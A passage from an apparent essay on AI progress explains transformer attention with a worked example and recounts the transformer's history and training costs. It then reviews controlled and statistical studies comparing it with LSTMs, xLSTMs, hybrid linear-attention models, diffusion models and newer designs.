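| Mary | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

To get a score, multiply the matching entries of the query and the key and add the results. For "Mary" this gives $2\times2 + 1\times0 + 0\times1 + 1\times0 = 4$. Then divide by the square root of the number of entries, here $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each and dividing by the total. The weight for "Mary" is

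$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} \approx 0.67$$

The output for "herself" is the weighted sum of the three values:

$$0.67\,(10, 0) + 0.09\,(0, 10) + 0.24\,(1, 1) \approx (6.9,\ 1.1)$$

The new representation of "herself" therefore consists mostly of information about Mary. "Mary" and "hurt" have queries of their own and go through the same calculation. If the queries, keys and values of all the words form the rows of three tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, one formula covers the whole sentence:

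$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The three words have nine scores between them, and no score depends on any other, so a chip can calculate all nine together. For fifty words there are 2,500 scores, and the chip can still calculate them in one go. This is how attention removes the serial step.

Attention requires much more computation on long texts, because the number of scores grows with the square of the length. An attention layer needs on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ words represented by $d$ numbers each, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of $n d^2$. With 512 numbers per word, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 words, but more once the text exceeds 512 words.

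Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that training would otherwise suffer when keys are long. Without the division, long keys tend to produce large scores, so one word gets nearly all the weight and a slight change in the scores hardly alters the output, a defect similar to that of Rosenblatt's on-off units.

The full design runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each attention layer, so that different heads can pick up different relations between words. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. When the transformer learns to produce text, a mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The network can then train on predicting every word of a known sentence at once without using the words it has to predict.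 When it generates new text, the later words don't exist yet, so it still has to produce one word at a time.

### Where the parts came from

Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern in Montreal, introduced attention to machine translation in 2014 with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. Translation systems of the time used two recurrent networks. An encoder squeezed the source sentence into a single list of numbers of fixed length, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. As the university textbook chapter *Attention* explains, accuracy collapsed on long inputs. Bahdanau's decoder could instead draw on the encoder's state at every source word, with weights

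$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(v^{T} \tanh\left(W[s_{i-1}; h_j]\right)\right)$$

where $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state before it writes word $i$, $h_j$ is the encoder's state at source word $j$, and the network learns $v$ and $W$.

Attention greatly improved translation quality, which researchers usually grade with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches human translations. Notes by Lex's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* reproduces results in which attention raised the score of otherwise similar networks from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training raised it to 28.5, still below the 33.3 of Moses, an older kind of system that translated phrase by phrase. On sentences without unknown words, the longer-trained network scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.2 to 35.6.

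Cho recalls in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* that Bahdanau came in one morning and went through the idea on paper, and that he himself sensed immediately it would work. This is close to the ideal case for a defender of proposition 2, because the insight came before any run. But Bahdanau was repairing a weakness that experiments with earlier systems had exposed.

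Other parts of the transformer came from elsewhere. Image-recognition researchers introduced residual connections in late 2015. These add a layer's input to its result, so that $x$ becomes $x + F(x)$, which lets corrections travel back through many layers without fading. Layer normalisation appeared in mid-2016. Adam, a training procedure from late 2014, gives each weight its own step size based on that weight's recent corrections. The ordinary layers between the transformer's attention layers use the same kind of unit as AlexNet, and both models were trained with dropout.

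Even attention without recurrence had a precedent in a small model for comparing pairs of sentences, which Uszkoreit and three colleagues published in 2016. Vaswani and colleagues claimed only that theirs was, to the best of their knowledge, the first system to turn one sequence into another using self-attention (attention among the words of a single passage) alone. They added the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the multiple heads and the overall arrangement.

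Layer normalisation, the last of the transformer's borrowed parts to appear, was published about eleven months before the transformer paper, so the parts could not have gone uncombined for longer than that. Backpropagation, by comparison, spent some fifteen years in near obscurity.

### What the experiments cost

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics chips. The base model had 65 million weights and took 100,000 training steps, or 12 hours. The big model had 213 million weights and took 300,000 slower steps, or 3.5 days. The training data was 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French.

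| System | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Compute for German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, recurrent | 24.6 | 39.9 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | $9.6\times10^{18}$ |
| Mixture of experts, recurrent | 26.0 | 40.6 | $2.0\times10^{19}$ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
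| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

On German, the base model beat every earlier system with about a third of the compute that ConvS2S needed. On French, it used much less compute than earlier systems but did worse than all of them, and only the big model set a record. (The paper's text gives this record as 41.0, but its abstract and results table give 41.8.) The transformer also analysed the grammar of English sentences well with almost no adjustment for the task, an early sign that it could do more than translate.

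The compute figures are estimates that multiply training time by the number of chips and the speed of each. For the base model,

$$43{,}200 \text{ seconds} \times 8 \times 9.5\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

This is about seven times the estimate for AlexNet. In a year, the machine could have trained 730 base models, at 12 hours each, or about 104 big models.

Some of these runs tested altered versions of the base model. The paper's table of variants lists 18 of them, scored on a separate set of German translations. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score from 25.8 to 24.9. Cutting the network from six layers to two lowered it to 23.7, and training without dropout lowered it to 24.6. Replacing the formula for word positions with learned values made almost no difference, and a wider inner layer raised the score to 26.2. If each version took about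 12 hours to train, one machine could have trained every model in the table, including the big one, in 13 days.

The design was therefore fairly robust, and inventing it did not require choosing exactly eight attention heads. However, the table includes no version without residual connections or layer normalisation, so it doesn't show whether the transformer would have worked before those parts existed.

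Would it have been affordable sooner? Vaswani and colleagues also give the speed of Nvidia's K40, a chip from late 2013, as $3.7\times10^{12}$ operations per second. Eight of those would have needed

$$12 \times \frac{9.5}{3.7} \approx 31 \text{ hours}$$

for the base model and nine days for the big one. A well-equipped laboratory could have afforded this in 2014, the year of Bahdanau's paper. Compute for the decisive run was clearly not what delayed the transformer from 2014 to 2017, in contrast to AlexNet's long wait for hardware.

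Sutskever made the same point to Patel with slightly larger numbers. He said the team used between 8 and 64 graphics chips, and that no single experiment in the paper needed more than the equivalent of about two 2025 chips. But a discovery takes more than the successful run. The paper's contribution note credits Niki Parmar with "countless model variants", most of which readers never saw.

### How the team got there

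Uszkoreit began thinking about self-attention around 2014. After the small model of 2016 worked, his collaborators used it in Google's search and advertising products, and he could not interest them in going further. His father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical too. Llion Jones, later one of the eight, had heard about self-attention from a colleague who doubted that the transformer would succeed. The colleague has since called this the biggest incorrect prediction of his life.

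The project revived over lunch in 2016, when Illia Polosukhin complained to Uszkoreit that his team needed a method fast enough to answer search questions within milliseconds. Ashish Vaswani joined them, then Parmar, Jones, Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate intern. Their early models only matched the LSTM.

Noam Shazeer, a veteran Google engineer, joined the team in 2017 after overhearing colleagues discuss the idea in a corridor. He had helped build the recurrent mixture-of-experts system, the best single model the transformer would have to beat. He wrote his own version of the team's code, and the results improved sharply. In Uszkoreit's view, ideas like self-attention need very careful implementation by a few experienced people before they show any promise.

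The first results were therefore misleading. The idea was sound, but the code was not yet good enough to show it, and a less stubborn team might have stopped when the model only matched the LSTM. Better programming helped much more than further runs of the old code would have, and automated programmers might be able to do some of that programming.

After Shazeer joined, the team experimented faster as it worked towards a conference deadline on 19 May 2017. Gomez remembers trying every combination of parts and tricks, taking things out, and tracing strange behaviour to mistakes such as a missing mask. He says the transformer's components came from extremely fast trial and error. Jones said at an NVIDIA event in 2024 that the team had started removing pieces to see how much worse the model would get, and to their surprise it got better. The final English-French score arrived about five minutes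 before they submitted the paper.

The inventors thought speed mattered. According to the note on contributions in "Attention Is All You Need", Kaiser and Gomez spent "countless long days" on a new code library, which greatly improved the results and accelerated the research. This is direct testimony against the strong form of proposition 2, and it dates from 2017, before the transformer's fame could give anyone a reason to embellish its history.

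If the final phase lasted four months and the team spent half of it waiting for training runs, chips ten times as fast would have saved less than two months of a path that took about three years. Most of the earlier time went on finding people who would take the idea seriously, a problem Werbos had faced in a more severe form.

Jones attributes the success to the researchers' freedom. In a talk reported by VentureBeat, he described the project as "very organic, bottom up", the result of conversations over lunch and at whiteboards, with no pressure from managers. He thinks that investors' demands and fear of being beaten to publication have since narrowed research, and compares the present to the period just before the transformer, when researchers kept adjusting recurrent networks for small gains. Sakana AI, the company he co-founded, now applies this principle in a group for speculative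 research (Sakana AI, 2026).

Jones is probably partly right, since a manager with quarterly targets would hardly have asked for a network without recurrence. But Sakana AI recruits researchers by promising freedom, so he has an interest in people believing this. His account also leaves out pressures that seem to have helped, such as a search product that needed fast answers and a deadline that kept people from sleeping. Many other researchers had freedom in those years and did not invent the transformer.

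According to MUFG, a Japanese financial group, Jones still sees great value in research on transformers but argues that a breakthrough would be a far more efficient way to reach the goal than scaling. He does not claim that present methods must fail. If he is right, a new paradigm could lead to AGI sooner without being necessary for it, and proposition 1 would be false.

### One invention or many

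On one reading, the transformer was a single leap: hundreds of researchers had the chips, the data and most of the parts, but lacked the idea of discarding recurrence. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, partly supports this, reporting that after 2015 researchers mostly modified existing attention mechanisms or applied them to other tasks. They must have run thousands of experiments in the two years before the transformer, nearly all with recurrent networks. Uszkoreit recalls that people raised their eyebrows because his proposal discarded all the existing architectures.

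On the other reading, the transformer was the last in a series of advances. Bahdanau's attention improved recurrent networks, the 2016 model handled a small task without recurrence, and residual connections and layer normalisation made deep networks easier to train. Each advance came from its own experiments. If those experiments had gone faster, all the parts might have been ready in 2015, and someone could have combined them sooner. Jones leans towards this reading. Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026) reports his view that the transformer was a breakthrough in engineering rather than architecture.

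The second reading fits the record better up to mid-2016, and the first fits the next eleven months. Separating the design from its performance makes the two easier to reconcile. Dropping recurrence was a sharp break in design, but the new model started out level with the LSTM and pulled ahead through many small improvements. A field can therefore change its basic architecture without a sudden jump in test scores. In late 2017 other researchers published scaling laws for LSTMs, so predictable gains from scale were not unique to the transformer.

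Hardware matters to both readings. The team compared queries and keys by multiplication partly because existing code for multiplying matrices was so fast; Bahdanau's formula was similar in theory but slower in practice. Buteau, in *Lessons from Llion Jones*, quotes Jones as saying that they designed the transformer to run as fast as possible on the chips of the day. Hoefler (2025) puts matrix multiplication at more than 95 per cent of the transformer's computation. Removing the serial step would have gained little on a processor that did one thing at a time. The transformer is thus a winner of Hooker's hardware lottery, although its designers deliberately suited it to the hardware.

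Shazeer has played down the advance even more. At the NVIDIA event he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. The industrial revolution could have run on steam, he said, but it would have been a pain. If he is right, the transformer saved a great deal of computing but wasn't strictly necessary for modern language models. Without it, researchers would have faced a handicap that more or better chips could partly have offset, not a binding constraint. Controlled tests have since found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so this handicap would have worsened as models grew.

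The transformer's development shows that eight chips and half-day training runs can be enough to develop a new architecture, and that trial and error can contribute much of the result. One success doesn't show how often teams with the same chips and freedom fail, and no one compiled oral histories of the failed projects. Nor can anyone rerun the years from 2014 to 2017 with twice as many chips, or without the chance corridor encounter that brought in Shazeer, to see how the outcome would have changed.

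The closest comparison is with the work of rival groups. ConvS2S, which came out a month before the transformer, also removed recurrence, kept attention and aimed to make training parallel. Since other groups were this close, the transformer would probably have appeared within a few years even if Google's team had never met. Its timing therefore probably depended less on one person's inspiration than on the state of the field, which experiments help to advance.

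The transformer is also on the middle rung of the ladder of changes, as a new architecture trained in the old way. Its inventors had a standard scored test and could find out overnight whether a change had helped. Researchers looking for a new learning principle, such as one that lets a model retain what it learns during use, might not know for months whether it worked, or even how to score it. Each experiment would then take longer, and the number of experiments they could run could limit progress more than it did in 2017.

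### Recognising what it was worth

"Attention Is All You Need" was a success at its conference but did not change the industry immediately. Around the time it was published, Shazeer proposed that Google replace its search index with one huge transformer, an idea Kaiser thought was ridiculous. At OpenAI, Sutskever suggested that his colleague Alec Radford try the transformer, which led to the first GPT models. Uszkoreit believes that Google could have had something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020 if it had pursued the design.

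When Sutskever cited the transformer's small budget, Patel said researchers came to build on the transformer because tests at higher and higher levels of compute kept showing that it worked. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas could tell which was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that his company had enough compute to convince itself and others. The company had raised $3 billion in total, while OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, according to estimates Patel cited.

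Sutskever is right that a first test can take little compute. A machine like the one used in 2017 could train fifty candidates the size of the base transformer in 25 days. But the result would depend on the test. The base transformer would have come first on English to German but behind every established system in the paper's comparison on English to French, and only a larger and longer run would have shown that rejecting it was a mistake.

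## Controlled comparisons of architectures

Researchers can measure how much later progress depended on the transformer by training old and new designs on the same text and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same performance. In these tests, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, from a factor of about eight in very small models to an extrapolated factor of several hundred at larger scales. An improvement that grows in this way may, like multi-query attention, look unremarkable in a small experiment, which is a problem for proposition 2.

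### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured performance by loss, a model's average surprise at the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-5.3}$, or about 1 in 200. To compare two methods, they fixed a loss and divided the compute the older method needed to reach it by the compute the newer one needed. This ratio is the newer method's compute-equivalent gain.

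They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights and exchanged one newer component at a time for an older one.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| Adam training procedure | Plain gradient steps with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary marking of word positions | The added pattern of 2017 | 1.44 |
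| SwiGLU units, which multiply two signals together | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Simplified normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Current schedule for shrinking the training steps | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains do not simply multiply. The researchers put back four older components at once to imitate the 2017 transformer. Based on the separate results, the model should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. Together, the tested changes whose benefit did not depend on scale reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

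They then trained an LSTM, the imitation 2017 transformer and the modern transformer at a range of sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target. Based on the fitted curves, the ratio is about 77 at 2017 levels of compute.

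Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data accounts for 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of two they assign to these models from other studies.

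### Why the gain grows

Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method and as $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one, where $C$ is compute. Let $f$ be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the new method reaches the same loss with only $C/f$. Then

$$A\,C^{-a} = B\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b}$$

and solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the exponent on $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the gain grows without limit as long as both curves hold.

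Gundlach and colleagues found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The difference looks small, but the power of $C$ is then

$$1 - \frac{0.067}{0.093} \approx 0.28$$

so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, since $10^{0.28} \approx 1.9$. The reason is that small exponents make improvement very expensive. To halve its loss above the floor, the transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute ($2^{1/0.093}$), while the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much ($2^{1/0.067}$).

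The imitation 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its successor's advantage grows by only about 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. Six years of refinements somewhat reduced the compute needed to train a transformer of any size but hardly changed how fast it improves with scale.

Gains that grow with compute can also make progress look like steady invention. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. The same paper estimates that its methods would seem to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, even though they had not improved on the previous year's transformer. An apparent stream of new ideas may therefore be one idea from 2017 that becomes more valuable as compute increases. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used statistics on published models instead of experiments,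 put the transformer's gain at only a factor of 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7.

The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ operations and another of a twentyfold gain at $10^{20}$. The estimates differ considerably, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. If this is right, even the factor of two in the remainder depends partly on scale.

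### How far to trust the numbers

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer took about $2\times10^{17}$ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by several orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. In a sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed and raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the LSTM's replacement and the better scaling rule accounted for most of it in every case.

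The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a single layer, although a two-layer version did worse at every size they tried. They took most of its settings from a careful 2017 study and tuned its learning rate separately. But they backpropagated through only 32 tokens at a time when training the LSTM, while the transformer could learn from connections across 128. This may have kept the LSTM from learning to use distant words, a limitation that would matter more as models improved. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Nobody has put as much effort into scaling LSTMs as into scaling transformers, which they note took the field years to learn to do well.

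On the other hand, the LSTM processes its input serially, so a training run takes longer than its number of operations suggests. For a company in a hurry, the transformer's advantage was probably larger than its compute-equivalent gain.

Recurrence did much better in another comparison. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a redesigned LSTM with a standard transformer in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights, and the largest run took $8.5\times10^{22}$ operations, several hundred thousand times as many as the largest in the other study. At equal compute, the xLSTM had the lower loss across the whole range.

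An ordinary LSTM must process text one step at a time because it passes its old summary through a nonlinear function at every step. The xLSTM only scales its memory down and adds to it, so a chip can process many steps together. Reading a long text also takes less computation than with attention, because the number of operations grows only in proportion to the length. Developers can therefore train a larger xLSTM with a given compute budget. The best xLSTM and the best transformer of a given size performed about equally well, so the xLSTM's advantage seems to come mostly from this saving in computation.

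The two architectures improved at almost the same rate. At 22 training tokens per weight, Beck and colleagues found exponents of 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM, and the differences at the other ratios they tested were 0.001 to 0.002. (These exponents are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues because the fitted curves have no floor.) Taken literally, the differences mean that the xLSTM's advantage shrinks by 5 to 14 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, but they are barely distinguishable from rounding. The study measured only loss, not performance on tasks. Some of its authors work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM.

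A recurrent network can evidently improve with scale about as fast as a transformer. Researchers might not have achieved this without the transformer, because the xLSTM also uses queries, keys and values and takes its overall layout from transformers. But the old LSTM's weakness lay in its particular design, and there was more than one way to fix it.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of leading models grew 4.2-fold per year. At that rate, compute takes about four years to grow by a factor of 352, so progress would have been delayed by about that long if nobody had found any of these improvements. This estimate is crude because it assumes that investors would have kept paying for slower progress and that someone would have overcome the LSTM's long training times. Still, it suggests that the largest architectural advance of the past decade sped up progress by only a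 few years, which fits Shazeer's comparison with steam engines better than the claim that paradigm shifts are the binding constraint.

### What a cheap experiment can miss

Imagine a successor that improves on the transformer as the transformer improved on the LSTM, with a gain that grows as $C^{0.28}$. Suppose it would save a factor of ten at $10^{24}$ operations. At $10^{18}$ operations, about a third of what the base transformer took in 2017, its gain would be

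$$\frac{10}{(10^{6})^{0.28}} \approx \frac{10}{48} \approx 0.21$$

The alternative design would need nearly five times as much compute as the established one. It would match the established design's efficiency only at about $3\times10^{20}$ operations, so a laboratory that judged it by small tests would discard it.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew enormously with scale, but detecting it did not require a large experiment. The transformer was already far ahead in the smallest comparisons. If the fitted curves hold below the tested range, the two would have performed equally well at around $10^{13}$ operations, which one of the chips the transformer's inventors used could perform in about a second. The inventors' early models merely matched the LSTM because the code was poor, not because the models were too small.

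Researchers can also check whether a new design's advantage grows with scale by training it at several small sizes and seeing whether its scaling curve is steeper than the old design's. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM and the transformer in three days on eight GPUs. Henry Josephson argued in a guest article for Epoch AI that the most valuable advances take a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Tom Davidson, who works on AI forecasting, replied that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford frontier runs.

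Josephson concedes part of this but objects that "small" experiments are now much larger, with leading laboratories running them on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. His own team tested three improvements on a model of 165 million weights and found a combined gain of about 3.5, compared with the 10 to 50 he credits to the transformer at large scale. Both views may well be right. Extrapolation would then work, but only from experiments large enough to make the difference in slope clear.

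Small tests also make some architectural changes look better than they are. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one shared set-up, on models of about 220 million weights. Most brought no improvement. Many had probably helped only with the particular code or task their inventors used.

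*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer changes on models of 1.2 billion weights. Only two improved the model by more than chance could explain. When the researchers tried one of these at 3 billion weights, training broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so testing only at 1.2 billion weights would have missed the problem.

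Rankings of whole architectures are no more stable. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including the standard transformer, versions with attention that needs less compute, and convolutional networks. The best design at one size was not always the best at another.

These results partly support proposition 2. Researchers proposed and tested dozens of changes over several years, and nearly all of them produced little. If automated programmers run many more experiments of this kind, they may mostly find more small gains and false positives. But the remedy for a misleading small experiment is usually a larger one, or the same one at several sizes, and both take compute. So the evidence counts against the claim that experiments do not matter, but supports the narrower claim that more small experiments will not be enough.

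Forethought goes further and argues that growing compute makes such discoveries hard to avoid. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, it argues, even a badly built one would beat the LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, which nobody could overlook. The argument is convincing once someone has built the new design and run it at scale. It is less convincing about how soon anyone would think of the design, or would pay for a large run after it had done worse than existing designs in every small one.

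### A scaling rule that small runs got wrong

A correction to the scaling laws themselves is the clearest case in which expensive experiments mattered. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how to divide a training budget between the number of weights, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a larger model leaves less compute for data. Their rule was roughly

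$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

With 100 times the compute, a developer should make the model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They found that size and data should grow about equally, so that 100 times the compute calls for ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. One of their fits was

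$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

DeepMind tested its scaling rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion weights and only 300 billion training tokens. According to the formula, limited size added 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited data added 0.25. Chinchilla's figures are 0.08 and 0.16, so its total is lower although it is a quarter the size. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

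Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how many times as much compute Kaplan's rule requires as the best division would, on the assumption that Hoffmann's fit is correct. It gives the following values:

| Training compute (operations) | Compute needed under Kaplan's rule, relative to the best division |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.4 |
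| $10^{23}$ | 7.3 |

Around $10^{19}$ operations, the two rules perform almost identically, so comparing them directly at that scale would have revealed nothing. At the scale of the largest models of 2022, the mistake wasted most of the computation. Training Chinchilla took about $6\times10^{23}$ operations, which would have taken some 245 years on the eight-chip machine used to train the original transformer.

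However, later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues traced Kaplan's error not only to the small size of his models, but also to leaving some of the weights out of the count and using a fixed-length warm-up at the start of every run. More careful small experiments might have caught the mistake earlier, but nobody looked for it that way until large experiments had shown that something was wrong. The correction is also only a tweak on the ladder of changes, so it shows how large an experiment it can take to test an idea, but not how people come up with a new paradigm.

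### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

The most successful alternatives to the transformer so far replace most of its attention layers with linear attention or state-space layers, which are closely related. Both store the preceding text in a fixed-size memory.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax step. The output for a word is then a sum of values weighted by the raw scores, and this sum can be rearranged:

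$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \left(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\right) q = S\,q$$

The table $S$ does not depend on the query, so the network can build it up one word at a time and then discard the word's key and value. For the keys and values in "Mary hurt herself",

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 1 & 10 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 20 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the query $(2, 1, 0, 1)$ gives $(42, 2)$. Dividing by the sum of the scores, 6, gives about $(7.0,\ 0.3)$, close to the $(6.9,\ 1.1)$ of ordinary attention. The table would still have eight numbers after a million words, whereas a transformer would store six million because it keeps a key and a value for every word.

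The drawback is a worse memory. Keys with four entries can point in at most four fully separate directions, so a table this small must mix words together once it stores more than four. Real models have much larger tables, but the same problem arises in long texts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers retrieve stated facts less reliably than a transformer of the same size, even with only about 4,000 tokens of background text.

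Hybrids therefore keep some full attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid by choosing which layers keep full attention, which suggests that the two designs are closely related. A common layout has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses this layout, as does *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) to test improved linear layers. Other released hybrids include Jamba and Nemotron-H.

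*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that full-attention layers look up information, while linear-attention layers help to form the query that determines what is looked up. The linear layers therefore contribute to retrieval as well as reducing computation.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) contains the best matched comparison. It trained transformers, purely linear models and three-to-one hybrids with 60 million to 760 million weights, using the same data and training settings. The hybrids needed less data and less compute than transformers to reach the same loss, and they also need less compute to run on long texts. But the exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable, so by the growth formula the hybrid's saving over the transformer should stay roughly constant as models grow, unlike the transformer's saving over the LSTM.

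Hybrids also have not removed a known weakness in reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* tested whether models could combine two facts without writing out the step between them, as in naming the birthplace of someone's teacher. It tried several ways of mixing attention with recurrent layers, and none made this reliable. Only this outcome has been published, not the individual runs, so other researchers cannot yet check how thorough the tests were.

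### Diffusion, changing memories and BDH-CQ

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in many of them at once, over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. This can make them faster to run. They are trained on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, which the network learns to fill in. The network is usually still a transformer, so the change is in what it learns to do, not in its architecture.

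Early comparisons at equal compute favoured ordinary language models over diffusion models. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that diffusion models improved with scale at about the same rate but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found that diffusion models did better when text was scarce and the models trained on it many times over. Diffusion may therefore become more attractive if a shortage of new text limits developers before a shortage of chips does.

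Another group of designs lets the model's memory learn while it reads. The linear layers in Olmo Hybrid already do this in a simple way. Before they store a value, they check what the table currently returns for that key, and add only a correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. (The full version also lets old entries fade.) This is essentially the learning rule that Widrow's group developed around 1960, now running inside a network that backpropagation has trained.

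Titans, a design that Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, replaces the table with a small neural network and adjusts that network's weights as it processes the text. In the developers' tests, it outperformed transformers of the same size, in models of up to 760 million weights. These results are promising, but they don't come from a large-scale comparison at equal compute. The memory also normally resets with each new text, so what it learns during use does not yet last.

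BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway presented in August 2026, departs further from current practice. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, it works on a problem in loops of internal calculation, feeding each result into the next loop, instead of writing out its steps in words as a reasoning model does. More loops take more time but no more memory. With 150 million weights, it solved almost 30 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, each of which requires inferring a visual rule from a few examples.

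Many models have scored far higher, but Pathway claims an advantage in cost. It says a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored slightly better but cost about 11 times as much to run. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, says he replicated the puzzle results himself, so the score is probably sound. The cost comparison is less informative because the OpenAI model can also write, program and answer questions, while Pathway has yet to build a full language model on its design.

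Pathway has not shown that BDH-CQ beats a transformer trained for the same puzzles with the same compute. It plans to scale the design up to 600 billion weights. Training it at a few intermediate sizes, with a matched transformer at each, would show much sooner and with less compute whether it improves faster with scale than a transformer does.

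## Where past progress came from: statistical studies

Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues can compare only a few methods, mostly at small scales. Statistical studies use published results from hundreds of models, so they can test whether language models improved through a few large jumps or many small steps. The distinction matters because faster experiments should speed up a field that advances by small steps, but may not speed up one that depends on rare jumps. The studies all found that progress was fast, but the transformer's share of it could be anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters.

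### What 231 models suggest

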